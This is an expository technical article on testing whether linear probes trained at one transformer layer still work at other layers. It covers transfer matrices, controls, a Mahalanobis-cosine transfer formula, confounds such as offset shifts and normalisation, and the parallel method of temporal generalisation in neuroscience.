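# Cross-layer probe transfer as a test of whether a variable's code stays stable through a transformer

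## What it means to test a probe at another layer

Cross-layer probe transfer tests whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, holds a piece of information in the same form across layers. A researcher trains a small decoder, or probe, to read some fact from the network's internal activity at one layer, then applies it to other layers without refitting it. If the probe works at another layer, the network probably holds the fact in much the same form at both. If it fails, the form may have changed, or the fact may no longer be there. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) takes this design from cognitive neuroscience, where researchers train a decoder on one moment of a brain recording and test it on others.

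### The stream that all layers share

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or moves in a game) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the network. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model of moderate size, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from the current token position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Counting the two additions as one,

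$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + o_{\ell+1}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at some token position after layer $\ell$ and $o_{\ell+1}$ is what the next layer contributes. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers exchange information by reading from it and writing to it.

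Addition works coordinate by coordinate, so every layer has to write in the same coordinates as the layers before it. If layer 3 adds a vector $v$, then $v$ is still a term of the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between has added $-v$. Layers may well delete information this way, because space in the stream is scarce. A single feed-forward part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space by reading information and writing its negative.

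They also point out that one could rotate the whole stream without changing the model's behaviour, provided one rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The proviso matters here. Rotate the stream at one layer alone and the later layers would misread it. A direction at layer 3 and the same direction at layer 20 therefore belong to one space, and it makes sense to carry a probe from one to the other. Two networks trained separately from scratch have no such common frame, and in a network without residual connections neighbouring layers may not even have the same width. (The rotation argument implies that single coordinates should have no special meaning. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they do, and provisionally blames Adam, the standard training algorithm. A linear probe can read any direction, so the finding does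 not undermine the test.)

Two layers can share a vector space and still encode a variable differently. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point against a common way of talking about transformers. Layers add their contributions to the residual stream, but each contribution is a nonlinear function of what came before, so the addition doesn't guarantee how an early pattern will look or what effect it will have at later layers. Whether a probe transfers depends on what the network learned, so researchers have to measure it.

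### Variables, codes and probes

A variable here is a quantity that varies between inputs and that the network may compute or use, such as whether a statement is true or which piece is on a certain square of a board. The variable's code at a layer is how its values are arranged in that layer's activations. In the simplest case, the code is a single direction. For example, activations for true statements might lie further along that direction than activations for false ones.

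The probe in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, is a typical one. At each layer they subtract the mean $\mu$ of the training activations and fit a vector $w$ such that

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network stays frozen throughout; only $w$ is fitted to the labels. They score the probe by AUC, the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 a coin toss, while a value below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards.

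### Why a score for each layer is not enough

The usual way to follow a variable through a network is to train a separate probe at every layer and plot the scores against depth. The plot shows where a linear probe can read the variable, but not whether the variable's code stays the same from layer to layer, because each probe can use a different direction.

A made-up network with two coordinates in its stream is enough to see this. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. After layers 1 and 2 the stream holds $(y, 0)$. Layer 3 adds $(-y, y)$, which erases the first coordinate and fills the second, so that the stream now holds $(0, y)$, and layer 4 leaves it alone. Four probes, one for each layer, all reach an AUC of 1. The plot is perfectly flat. But the layer-1 probe reads the first coordinate, and at layer 3 it finds a zero there for every statement. The full set of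 scores looks like this:

| Probe from | Tested at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The flat plot is the diagonal of this table, but the change of code appears only in the off-diagonal entries. If layer 3 had added $(0, y)$ without erasing anything, the layer-1 probe would have kept working through the last layer.

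Something similar happens in real models. For simple statements such as "Paris is in France", Poulis and colleagues found nearly perfect probes from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onwards, which looks like one long plateau on the usual plot. But the probes from early layers point in different directions, while those from late layers resemble one another. What the probes pick up also changes along the plateau, and in the early layers it is not quite truth. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0, and this problem disappeared only in the middle layers.

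Probes trained at two stages of a model's training can also be equally accurate but have different directions. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, probed a small language model before and after reinforcement learning for the difference between reasoning questions and factual ones. The AUC was 1.00 at both stages, but the cosine between the two probes' directions averaged only 0.445, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

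### Running the test

The experimenter first chooses a variable and a token position, and keeps the position the same at every layer so that differences between positions aren't mistaken for differences between layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, studied an 8-layer transformer that had learned Sudoku from written-out solutions. Their 243 yes-or-no variables recorded whether each digit was already present in each row, column and box. They read the residual stream at the marker that ends the list of clues, where the model has seen the whole starting board but has not yet placed a digit. Poulis and colleagues used the full stop at the end of each statement, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole statement.

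The experimenter then runs the network once on each input and saves the stream after every layer. The training and test sets must be split by example, with the same split at every layer. Suppose that statement 17 is in the training set at layer 5 and in the test set at layer 6. Its vector at layer 6 is its vector at layer 5 plus one layer's output, often a near copy, so a probe that had only memorised statement 17 would get it right. This leak would be worst between neighbouring layers, where the copies are closest, and would make a code look more stable over short distances than it is. If inputs come in families, each family should be kept within one set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which carries probes from one model to another, holds out one of eight groups of prompts at a time. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained on 5,120 puzzles and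 tested on 1,280.

The experimenter then trains one probe per layer, with identical settings, and scores every probe at every layer. For a 32-layer model, this gives 1,024 scores. The scores form a transfer matrix, like the small one above, with training layers as rows and test layers as columns. Cells to the right of the diagonal show forward transfer, from a layer to a later one, and cells to the left show backward transfer. The choice of score matters because an offset shift, in which all activations move together, can make a probe's threshold wrong without changing how the probe ranks examples. Such a shift can change accuracy but doesn't affect AUC.

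The score in a cell means little without a comparison, and the first comparison is with the probe trained at the test layer itself. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* treats the target's own probe as the ceiling for a transferred one, and the same rule applies between layers. An AUC of 0.75 is poor at a layer whose own probe reaches 0.98, but close to the best possible where that probe reaches only 0.76.

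To find the baseline scores that chance alone can produce, the experimenter shuffles the labels at random, trains and tests the probe again, and repeats this many times. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a probe that predicts an unusual class of responses in a 70-billion-parameter model. The real probe's balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at the bottom layer to a plateau between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 onwards, it scored higher than all 200 shuffled-label probes.

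This control only rules out lucky fits. Nabi's probe fell to an AUC of 0.48 when trained on random labels, but a classifier that saw only the word frequencies in each prompt reached 0.99, so those scores don't show whether Nabi's perfect-scoring probe had found anything beyond vocabulary. The problem is worse for transfer tests because information about words is available from the first layers on. A probe that uses it might transfer widely and be mistaken for evidence of a stable code for the variable being studied. It helps to have a baseline for how much can be predicted from the input. *From Behavior to Mechanism* trained an identical probe on a small model that never gave the responses in question. That probe reached 0.72, so only the roughly 14 points by which the large model's probe beat it could reflect something particular to the large model. Part of that margin may still come from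 the large model representing the same prompts more fully.

The remaining control is a second probe, trained at the same layer on other data. Even at the same layer, probes with good scores can have different directions. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of small puzzle-solving networks, probes for the same Sudoku variable had a cosine of about 0.71 across random seeds, and several maze probes with accuracies around 80 per cent had no reproducible direction. With that much variation, a cosine of 0.7 between layers 5 and 6 would not be evidence of change. Other estimators are much less noisy. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, took the difference between the average activations of two classes as the concept's direction and estimated that noise alone would give a cosine of 0.970. The average cosine between the first and last layers of the stretches where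 the concepts took shape was 0.285, far too low for noise to explain.

The second probe helps interpret scores as well as directions. If two probes read layer 5 equally well but only one still works at layer 12, the other failed because of chance differences in training, and the layer-5 code is still present at layer 12 in some form.

### Five things the network may have done

When an experimenter has the matrix and its controls, these are the explanations to choose between:

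- A stable code keeps its form, so that one fixed probe can read it at every layer in a range.
- A drifting code changes a little at each layer, and probes transfer to near layers but fail at far ones.
- A rotated code has changed direction, but a linear map fitted to activations in general, without the variable's labels, recovers it.
- A re-encoded code is one that later layers have newly computed in another form, which such a general map does not recover.
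- An added code is a second copy, written in a new direction while the first copy stays in place.

### Reading the matrix

Transfer matrices show five patterns, alone or in combination. Each makes some of these explanations more likely, but none is conclusive. It helps to look first at the diagonal, where each probe is tested on its own layer. If a layer's own probe is at chance, there may be nothing in that layer to read, so a failed transfer into it is not evidence about the form of the code.

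A filled square, in which every probe from a range of layers works at every other layer in the range, suggests a stable code. For example, Kniazev and Fijalkow found that probes from layers 4 to 7 read one another's layers almost without error, while probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at all later layers. A filled square doesn't rule out an added code, because the network may have written a second copy of the variable that the probes don't use. It also doesn't show that the later layers use what the probes read.

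In a diagonal band, scores are high near the diagonal and fall with distance on both sides, as they would if the code drifted. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found this smooth decline in probes that predict whether a prompt will jailbreak a model. Directions can change fast enough across layers to produce such a band. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), most of the directions for steering a model's behaviour had a cosine of about 0.5 with their own versions two layers away. At eight layers away, the cosine was hardly higher than between random directions. But a band can also appear when the code stays the same and unrelated activity builds up around it, because a probe trained to ignore the unrelated activity at layer 5 hasn't been trained on the unrelated activity at layer 15.

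Separate blocks, as in the made-up network above, suggest that the code changes mainly within a few layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports two families of layers in a model probed for its preferences. Late-layer probes predicted well throughout the late family, but transfer between the early and late halves was poor in both directions. The matrix alone cannot distinguish a rotated code from a re-encoded one; that requires the general map from the list above. The blocks may also simply hold two different variables that happen to share their labels. This can easily happen. The early-layer truth probes of Poulis and colleagues depended heavily on whether a sentence contained a "not", and no score on purely affirmative statements would have revealed this.

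Sometimes only one triangle of the matrix has high scores, because early probes work at later layers but late probes fail at earlier ones. A natural guess is that the model has added a second code for the variable. Later layers would then still hold the old copy that the early probe reads, along with a new copy that the late probe relies on and early layers lack. A signal that grows stronger with depth can produce a similar pattern. The jailbreak probes of Kirch and colleagues did better on deeper layers than on shallower ones, but overall accuracy also rose with depth, so part of the asymmetry may only mean that the deeper layers were easier to read. A rough correction is to subtract chance from each score and from the score of the test layer's own probe, then divide the first result by the second.

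A probe that has lost the variable should have an AUC of about 0.5. If a cell's AUC is reliably lower, the probe still separates the classes to some degree but ranks them in the wrong order. Zacharopoulos and colleagues found such cells in a language model that read Greek sentences in the usual word order and in a rarer one. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 fell below chance on a run of early layers, where it labelled 99.3 per cent of the rarer sentences as usual. It also labelled 98.0 per cent of the usual sentences as usual, so it was giving nearly every sentence the same label, as a probe with a displaced threshold would. The AUC and a change of sign in the probes' weights around layer 22 are better evidence of a reversal. However, the probes were trained on only four statistics of the activation vectors (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), so the reversal may be specific to those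 statistics and may not show how directions in the residual stream behaved.

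## Why a probe transfers to another layer or fails

Each score in a transfer matrix depends on how far apart the probe's outputs for the two classes are at the test layer, and on how much those outputs vary within each class. One can calculate both exactly in a simple model of the activations. The result explains most of the patterns in transfer matrices, including some that look like a change of code even though the old code remains.

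### The transfer formula

Suppose that at layer $j$ the activations for true statements and those for false statements form two Gaussian clouds of the same shape. The vector $\delta_j$ runs from the centre of the false cloud to the centre of the true one. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ describes the scatter within each cloud, including how much the activations vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. This scatter is noise for the probe, but much of it may be other information that the network carries about the same statements.

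A probe $w$ gives each statement the score $w \cdot h$. The average scores of the two classes differ by $w^\top\delta_j$, and within a class the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_j w}$. The ratio of the two is the probe's separation, usually written $d'$:

$$d'_j(w) = \frac{w^\top \delta_j}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_j w}}$$

The AUC follows from it. Draw one true and one false statement at random. The gap between their scores is Gaussian, with mean $w^\top\delta_j$ and twice the variance of a single score, so the true statement comes out ahead with probability

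$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\big(d'/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A separation of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92.

The linear probe with the largest separation at layer $j$ is Fisher's discriminant, $w_j = \Sigma_j^{-1}\delta_j$. The inverse covariance reduces the weight on noisy directions and lets the probe use one coordinate to cancel noise in another. Its separation, $d'_{j\to j}$, is $\sqrt{w_j^\top \Sigma_j w_j}$.

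Now carry the probe from layer $i$ to layer $j$. The definition of $w_j$ implies that $\delta_j = \Sigma_j w_j$, and substituting this into the formula for the separation gives

$$d'_{i\to j} = \frac{w_i^\top \Sigma_j w_j}{\sqrt{w_i^\top \Sigma_j w_i}} = d'_{j\to j} \cdot \frac{w_i^\top \Sigma_j w_j}{\sqrt{w_i^\top \Sigma_j w_i}\,\sqrt{w_j^\top \Sigma_j w_j}}$$

The last fraction is the Mahalanobis cosine of the two probes. It is an ordinary cosine except that $\Sigma_j$ weights directions in proportion to how much the activations vary along them. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on statements of a single class at layer $j$. The share of the layer's own separation that a transferred probe keeps is therefore equal to this correlation. This means one can compute the cosine from the scores, without estimating a covariance matrix that has thousands of rows.

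Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove these relations for probes carried from one dataset to another, and the algebra is the same for layers. The AUC step requires only the probe's scores to be Gaussian within each class, not the full activations. If the two classes have different covariances, one can use their average. The probe from layer $i$ can be of any kind, but the probe at the test layer has to be close to Fisher's. Logistic regression usually is when the classes are well separated, but the difference between class means often isn't.

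Most published Mahalanobis cosines differ from the one in this formula, which uses the within-class covariance. Ying and colleagues prefer the total covariance, which includes both the difference between the classes and the scatter within them, because it makes the AUC almost a linear function of the cosine. The two versions can differ considerably. When the within-class cosine is 0.5, the total version is 0.63 if the layer's own separation is 2, and 0.88 if it is 6.

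### What a change of direction costs

If the noise is equal in all directions, the Mahalanobis cosine is simply the cosine of the angle between the two probes. The cost of a turn then depends on how readable the variable is at the test layer:

| Angle between probes | Cosine | AUC if the layer's own $d'$ is 2 | AUC if it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
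| 60° | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

A turn of 60° lowers AUC by 16 points in the third column and by less than 2 in the fourth. So when a variable is easy to read, its direction can turn considerably between layers while transfer scores stay high across the whole square. This may be true of nearly perfect probes, like those of Poulis and colleagues for simple statements.

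The formula also improves on the rough correction of subtracting chance and dividing by the layer's own score. With an own separation of 6 and a turn of 60°, that correction gives 0.97, which wrongly suggests that almost nothing changed. Converting each AUC to a separation with $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$ and then dividing gives the true cosine of 0.5. The conversion fails when a probe makes no ranking errors on the test set, because the separation is then infinite, but the correlation between the probes' scores still works.

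Small turns between layers can add up. Suppose the code turns by 10° at every layer, always in the same plane. Neighbouring layers then have a cosine of 0.98, and if a probe's separation on its own layer is 2, the AUC barely drops from one layer to the next. The AUC falls to 0.89 three layers away and 0.76 six layers away. At nine layers, the probes are at right angles and transfer fails. If the turning continued, a probe 18 layers away would rank the statements backwards.

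But equal rotations per layer can add up to different total rotations. If each layer turned the code by the same 10° towards a new direction, orthogonal to all the earlier ones, the cosine after $n$ layers would be $0.985^n$. After nine layers it would still be 0.87, with an AUC of 0.89, and it would take about 45 layers to fall to 0.5. Comparisons between neighbouring layers give the same result in both cases, so they can't show how far a probe will transfer.

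### Changes that upset only the threshold

A probe classifies statements using a direction and a threshold, and the threshold is more fragile. Suppose true statements score +1 on average and false ones −1, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at zero then classifies 84 per cent of statements correctly. If every score rises by 3 at the next layer, the averages become +4 and +2. Nearly all the true statements still score above zero, but so do 98 per cent of the false ones, so accuracy falls to 51 per cent while the AUC stays at 0.92.

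This is an offset shift, which a layer can produce by writing an output whose average isn't zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that a network may come to rely on such averages as a constant term. An experimenter who needs to measure accuracy can subtract each layer's mean activation before training and testing. This correction needs no labels, and the mix of classes can't distort it because the same statements pass through every layer.

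Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their Sudoku probes from the end of the clues to later points in the solution. As the grid filled up, the share of fully correct readings fell towards zero, but the AUC of the probes from layers 4 to 7 stayed at about 1.0. The problem was the probes' thresholds, which suited much emptier boards. Late in a puzzle, almost every digit is present in almost every row, column and box.

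They also scored their layer-by-layer matrix by exact match, which counts a reading as correct only if a digit's status is right in all 27 rows, columns and boxes. If each answer were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 6 per cent of readings would pass. Thresholds may therefore partly explain why their early probes failed at later layers.

Growing activations cause a similar problem. Suppose the classes score 4 and 6 on average, with a noise of 1 and a threshold of 5. Doubling every activation raises the averages to 8 and 12 and the noise to 2. Accuracy drops from 84 to 53 per cent, but the AUC stays the same because signal and noise have grown by the same factor. Centring the activations first would have prevented the drop in accuracy.

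AUC gives this protection only against changes that affect every statement alike. If the activations of long statements grow more than those of short ones, the order of the scores can change. An offset that varies from statement to statement adds noise, and one that depends on the class alters $\delta_j$.

### A second copy that looks like a rotation

Consider an early layer with mean difference $(2, 0)$. A later layer leaves the first coordinate alone and writes a stronger copy of the variable into the second, so the mean difference there is $(2, 6)$. The noise is 1 in each coordinate at both layers. This is an added code, and it gives the following scores:

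| Probe from | Tested at the early layer | Tested at the late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Late layer | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The early probe reads the first coordinate and works as well at the late layer as at the early layer, where it was trained. The late probe puts three times as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first, and at the early layer the second coordinate holds only noise. The cosine between the two probes is 0.32, an angle of 72°, even though the copy in the first coordinate stays the same across layers. A low cosine between probes therefore does not by itself show that the original code has rotated.

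Neither the asymmetry nor the low cosine shows whether the network rotated the old code or kept it and added another. Since the noise is the same at both layers, the cosine is 0.32 in both directions of transfer. The forward and backward scores differ only because the early layer's own separation is 2 and the late layer's is 6.3. A network that abandoned the old direction, wrote the variable 72° away from it, and gathered enough evidence to raise the separation to 6.3 would have the same transfer matrix as the one above. If the separation had stayed at 2, the same turn would give 0.67 both ways.

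We have to track individual statements to tell whether the first copy stayed in place or the network rotated the whole space. If the first copy stays in place, each statement keeps its own value on it, including noise, so the early probe's scores at the two layers have a correlation of 1 within each class. If the network had rotated the whole space by 72°, noise included, the correlation would be 0.32. In a real network, later layers add unrelated material on top of the old copy, which lowers the correlation even when the copy itself is unchanged. Measuring the same correlation along random directions shows how much lowering to expect.

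### A probe's weights and the direction in which the variable is written

So far we have assumed that the noise is equal in all directions, which makes the best probe point along the mean difference. When the noise is unequal or correlated, the best probe generally points in a different direction. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers about this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), because many read a decoder's weights as a map of where the brain holds the signal.

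Their simplest example has two recording channels. The first picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$, so the second channel gets as much weight as the first even though it contains none of the signal.

In another example, the class averages are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so the classes differ only in the first channel. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. Fisher's discriminant is proportional to $(1, 2)$, which puts twice as much weight on the channel that has no class information. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, adding the second channel cancels part of the noise in the first.

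For a transfer test, suppose these are two coordinates of the residual stream, and that at a later layer the covariance changes from −0.30 to +0.30 while the class averages stay the same. The best probe at that layer is proportional to $(1, -2)$. The ordinary cosine between the two probes is −0.6, which looks like a partial reversal even though the network has not moved the variable. The first probe still reaches an AUC of 0.90 at the later layer, compared with almost 1.00 for that layer's own probe.

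Haufe and colleagues give a formula for getting from the weights to the direction in which the variable is written, which they call the activation pattern. For a single probe,

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the activations, both classes together. Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. For the weights $(1, 2)$ in their example the formula gives a pattern proportional to $(1, 0)$, as it should. If the probe is Fisher's, the pattern points along $\delta_j$, so one can also take the difference between the class averages directly.

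Comparing patterns between layers shows whether the network has moved the variable, while a transfer score shows whether one fixed readout still works, which also depends on the noise. One weakness of patterns is that they include everything that correlates with the labels in the dataset, such as the presence of a "not".

The distinction also helps explain scores below chance. If the mean difference keeps its direction from layer $i$ to layer $j$, then $w_i^\top\delta_j$ is a positive multiple of $\delta_i^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}\delta_i$, which is always positive. A change in the noise can then push the AUC down towards 0.5 but never below it. So if the probe is close to Fisher's, a reliable AUC under 0.5 means that the mean difference has changed direction. The change can be much smaller than a reversal. With the noise of the second example at both layers, a 45° turn in the mean difference, from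 $(3, 0)$ to $(3, -3)$, leaves the probe $(1, 2)$ with an AUC below 0.001.

### A few dimensions of very large variance

A few coordinates of a transformer's activations often vary far more than the rest, and Belrose and colleagues note that these tend to be unevenly spread over the layers. If a probe is trained at a layer before such a coordinate appears, training may leave a small weight on it because the weight barely affects accuracy there. For example, suppose the probe has a weight of 1 on the coordinate that carries the variable, with a separation of 2, and a weight of 0.05 on a second coordinate. The second weight is harmless while its coordinate has a variance of 1. If the variance rises to 10,000 at a later layer, that weight adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.61, even though the cosine similarity between this probe and one trained at the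 later layer is 0.999.

In this example, a probe trained at the later layer would transfer backward, because it would have learned to ignore the second coordinate. Backward transfer can fail if the probe instead uses that large coordinate to cancel noise elsewhere, because the earlier layer lacks it. Belrose and colleagues trained translators, which map a layer's activations to the format of the last layer, and found larger losses when they moved a translator from a layer with a large coordinate to one without it than when they did the reverse.

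### Normalisation and standardisation

In most current transformers, each part of a layer reads a normalised version of the stream. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If later layers double the length of the vector without changing an old copy of the variable, a probe on the raw stream can still read the copy at its original size, but the next layer receives it at half its former size relative to the whole vector. The standard deviation also differs between tokens, so dividing by it can change the order of their probe scores.

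An experimenter can probe the stream before or after normalisation. The raw stream has one set of coordinates across layers, but activations saved after normalisation do not, because each layer has its own gains. A direction taken from one layer's normalised activations may therefore fail on another's because the gains differ.

Standardising the data raises the same issue. Many researchers rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 before they train a probe, which removes offsets and keeps large coordinates from dominating. But if they rescale each layer separately, the same weights correspond to a different direction in the raw stream at each layer. For example, suppose a variable is encoded equally in two coordinates, with a mean difference of 1.41 and a noise variance of 1 in each. At a later layer, the noise variance of the second coordinate rises to 100. A probe that keeps its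 raw weights scores 0.58 there, one that keeps its standardised weights scores 0.76, and the layer's own probe scores 0.84. The 0.76 is a fair result, but the test is more lenient because the experimenter has refitted the scale of every coordinate to the new layer.

### Several probes that are equally good

If the network stores a variable redundantly, nothing in the probe's training favors one copy over another. When two coordinates hold identical copies, including the noise, a probe can read the first, the second or any mixture of the two with the same AUC. If a later layer erases the second copy, a probe that reads only the first keeps its AUC, while one that reads only the second drops to chance.

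In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) show that a probe can read truth from several directions in the same model. They trained a truth probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions, all orthogonal to one another, classified statements well across the different kinds of truth.

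Directions in which the activations hardly vary add to the ambiguity. A probe's weights along these directions have almost no effect on its scores, so training leaves them more or less arbitrary, but they count fully in the ordinary cosine. The activations in this study had 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 200. The ordinary cosine between a probe for definitions and one for empirical facts was close to zero, yet the definitions probe had an AUC of 0.99 on the empirical-facts data.

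Training one probe on several sources can find a direction that separate training misses. In the truth study, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were close to chance on sycophantic lies, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user, but a probe trained on all the types of statement did well on all of them. The equivalent for layers is to train a single probe on the pooled activations from layers $i$ and $j$.

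A pooled probe can score well at two layers that encode the variable differently, so a good score isn't evidence that the code stayed the same. Suppose the variable lies only in the first coordinate at one layer and only in the second at another, with a separation of 2 at each. The probe $(1, 1)$, which is the sum of these two unrelated directions, reaches an AUC of 0.84 at both layers. Ying and colleagues consider a similar explanation for their general truth direction, which predicted truth in every domain, although steering along it slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers.

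### The strength of regularisation

Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, Fisher's discriminant becomes $(\Sigma_j + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta_j$. When $\lambda$ is small, this is the optimal probe. When it is very large, the covariance hardly matters and the probe points along the mean difference. The same $\lambda$ can have different effects at different layers. If activations are ten times as large at one layer as at another, their variances are a hundred times as large, so the penalty is a hundredth as strong relative to them. Two probes may then differ in direction because only one of them cancels noise.

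The choice of regularisation penalty can change the result of a probe comparison. In the truth study, Ying and colleagues found that probes for sycophantic lies and probes for other falsehoods were less alike in chat models than in their base models. For the two pairs of Qwen models, this difference appeared only when they raised the regularisation setting from 0.0001 to 1. Claims about how directions change between layers also need to be checked over a range of penalties.

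### From symptom to cause

Many of these causes produce the same pattern in a transfer matrix, but most of the checks that distinguish them need only the saved activations and the labels. For nearly every failure, we can compute the numerator and denominator of the separation, $w_i^\top\delta_j / \sqrt{w_i^\top\Sigma_j w_i}$, individually to see whether the signal along the probe shrank or the noise grew.

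| Symptom | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy collapses but AUC holds | Offset shift, or growing activations with a threshold away from zero | Subtract each layer's mean; if accuracy is still low, refit only the threshold |
| AUC is low, and so is the score of the layer's own probe | The variable is hard to read at that layer, or the code has changed as well | Convert both scores to $d'$ and divide |
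| AUC falls steadily with distance | The code turns, or noise builds up around a fixed code | Compute signal and noise along the probe separately; compare mean differences between layers |
| Forward transfer works and backward transfer is poor | Added code, or a turned code that has become easier to read | Correlate the early probe's scores at the two layers within each class, with random directions as the standard |
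| Transfer is poor both ways, though each layer's own probe is good | Rotated code, or re-encoded code | Fit a general map between the layers without the labels, then carry the probe through it |
| Ordinary cosine is low but transfer is good | Arbitrary weights where activations hardly vary, or a change in which noise the probe cancels | Remove the low-variance directions and recompute the cosine; compare activation patterns |
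| Ordinary cosine is high but transfer is poor | A small weight on a coordinate whose variance has become very large | Remove the few coordinates of highest variance and score again |
| AUC is reliably below 0.5 | The variable's mean difference has changed, or another variable that went along with the labels has | Compare mean differences; repeat on data where the labels are independent of the suspected variable |
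| Some probes from a layer transfer and others don't | Several equally good directions, or too little training data | Retrain on other samples and on larger ones; remove the first direction and train again |
| The result depends on preprocessing | Standardisation, layer normalisation or regularisation | Repeat on raw and normalised activations and over a range of penalties |

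## Decoders tested across time in brain recordings

The transfer matrix comes from neuroscience, where its rows and columns stand for moments in time instead of layers. Researchers there call the test temporal generalisation. They use the term "dynamic coding" when a variable stays readable throughout but decoders trained at one moment fail at another. The term would cover a drifting, rotated or re-encoded code, and often an added one.

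### Early cross-time decoding in monkeys

Meyers, Freedman and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Population Coding of Category Information in Inferior Temporal and Prefrontal Cortex*, used the method on recordings from two macaques that sorted computer-blended pictures of cats and dogs into the two categories. A monkey saw one picture for 600 milliseconds, remembered its category through a one-second delay, and released a lever if a second picture belonged to the same category. The recordings covered 443 neurons in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and 525 in prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for working memory.

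The decoder averaged the activity patterns for each category and assigned each new trial to the category whose average it correlated with more strongly. To check that the neurons carried the category and not just the look of particular animals, Meyers and colleagues trained the decoder on some of the animals and tested it on others. The decoder worked on the new animals in both areas, but the pattern that carried the category changed over the course of a trial. Single neurons held the information for a much shorter time than the population as a whole, because small groups of neurons carried it in turn. The code changed in a similar way in the made-up network with two coordinates, where the third layer moved the variable from one coordinate to the other.

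Two choices in this analysis narrow the possible explanations for a failed transfer. First, the decoder uses correlation, which stays the same when every neuron's activity rises by an equal amount or by an equal factor. A uniform change in firing rate therefore can't cause the failure, though a change that differs between neurons can. Second, Meyers and colleagues built artificial trials from neurons that were mostly recorded in separate sessions, which removes any noise the neurons share, so a change in shared noise can't explain why their decoders failed at other times. However, artificial trials don't show how well a decoder could have read the whole population on a single real trial.

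Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, found both changing and stable activity patterns within one trial. A cue indicating to the monkey which rule applied set off a rapid series of patterns in prefrontal cortex. The cortex then settled into a stable, low-activity state that differed according to the rule.

### What the shapes mean

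King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, stated the method in general form and simulated the matrices that different kinds of activity would produce. A single source that stays active gives a filled square. A chain of sources, each briefly active in turn, gives a diagonal band. If a source from early in the chain becomes active again later, decoders trained on one episode also work in the other, which adds patches away from the diagonal. All three patterns can have identical scores on the diagonal. A source that reverses its polarity gives patches below chance. King and Dehaene recommend scoring with AUC, which is safer than accuracy here, as it is in tests across layers.

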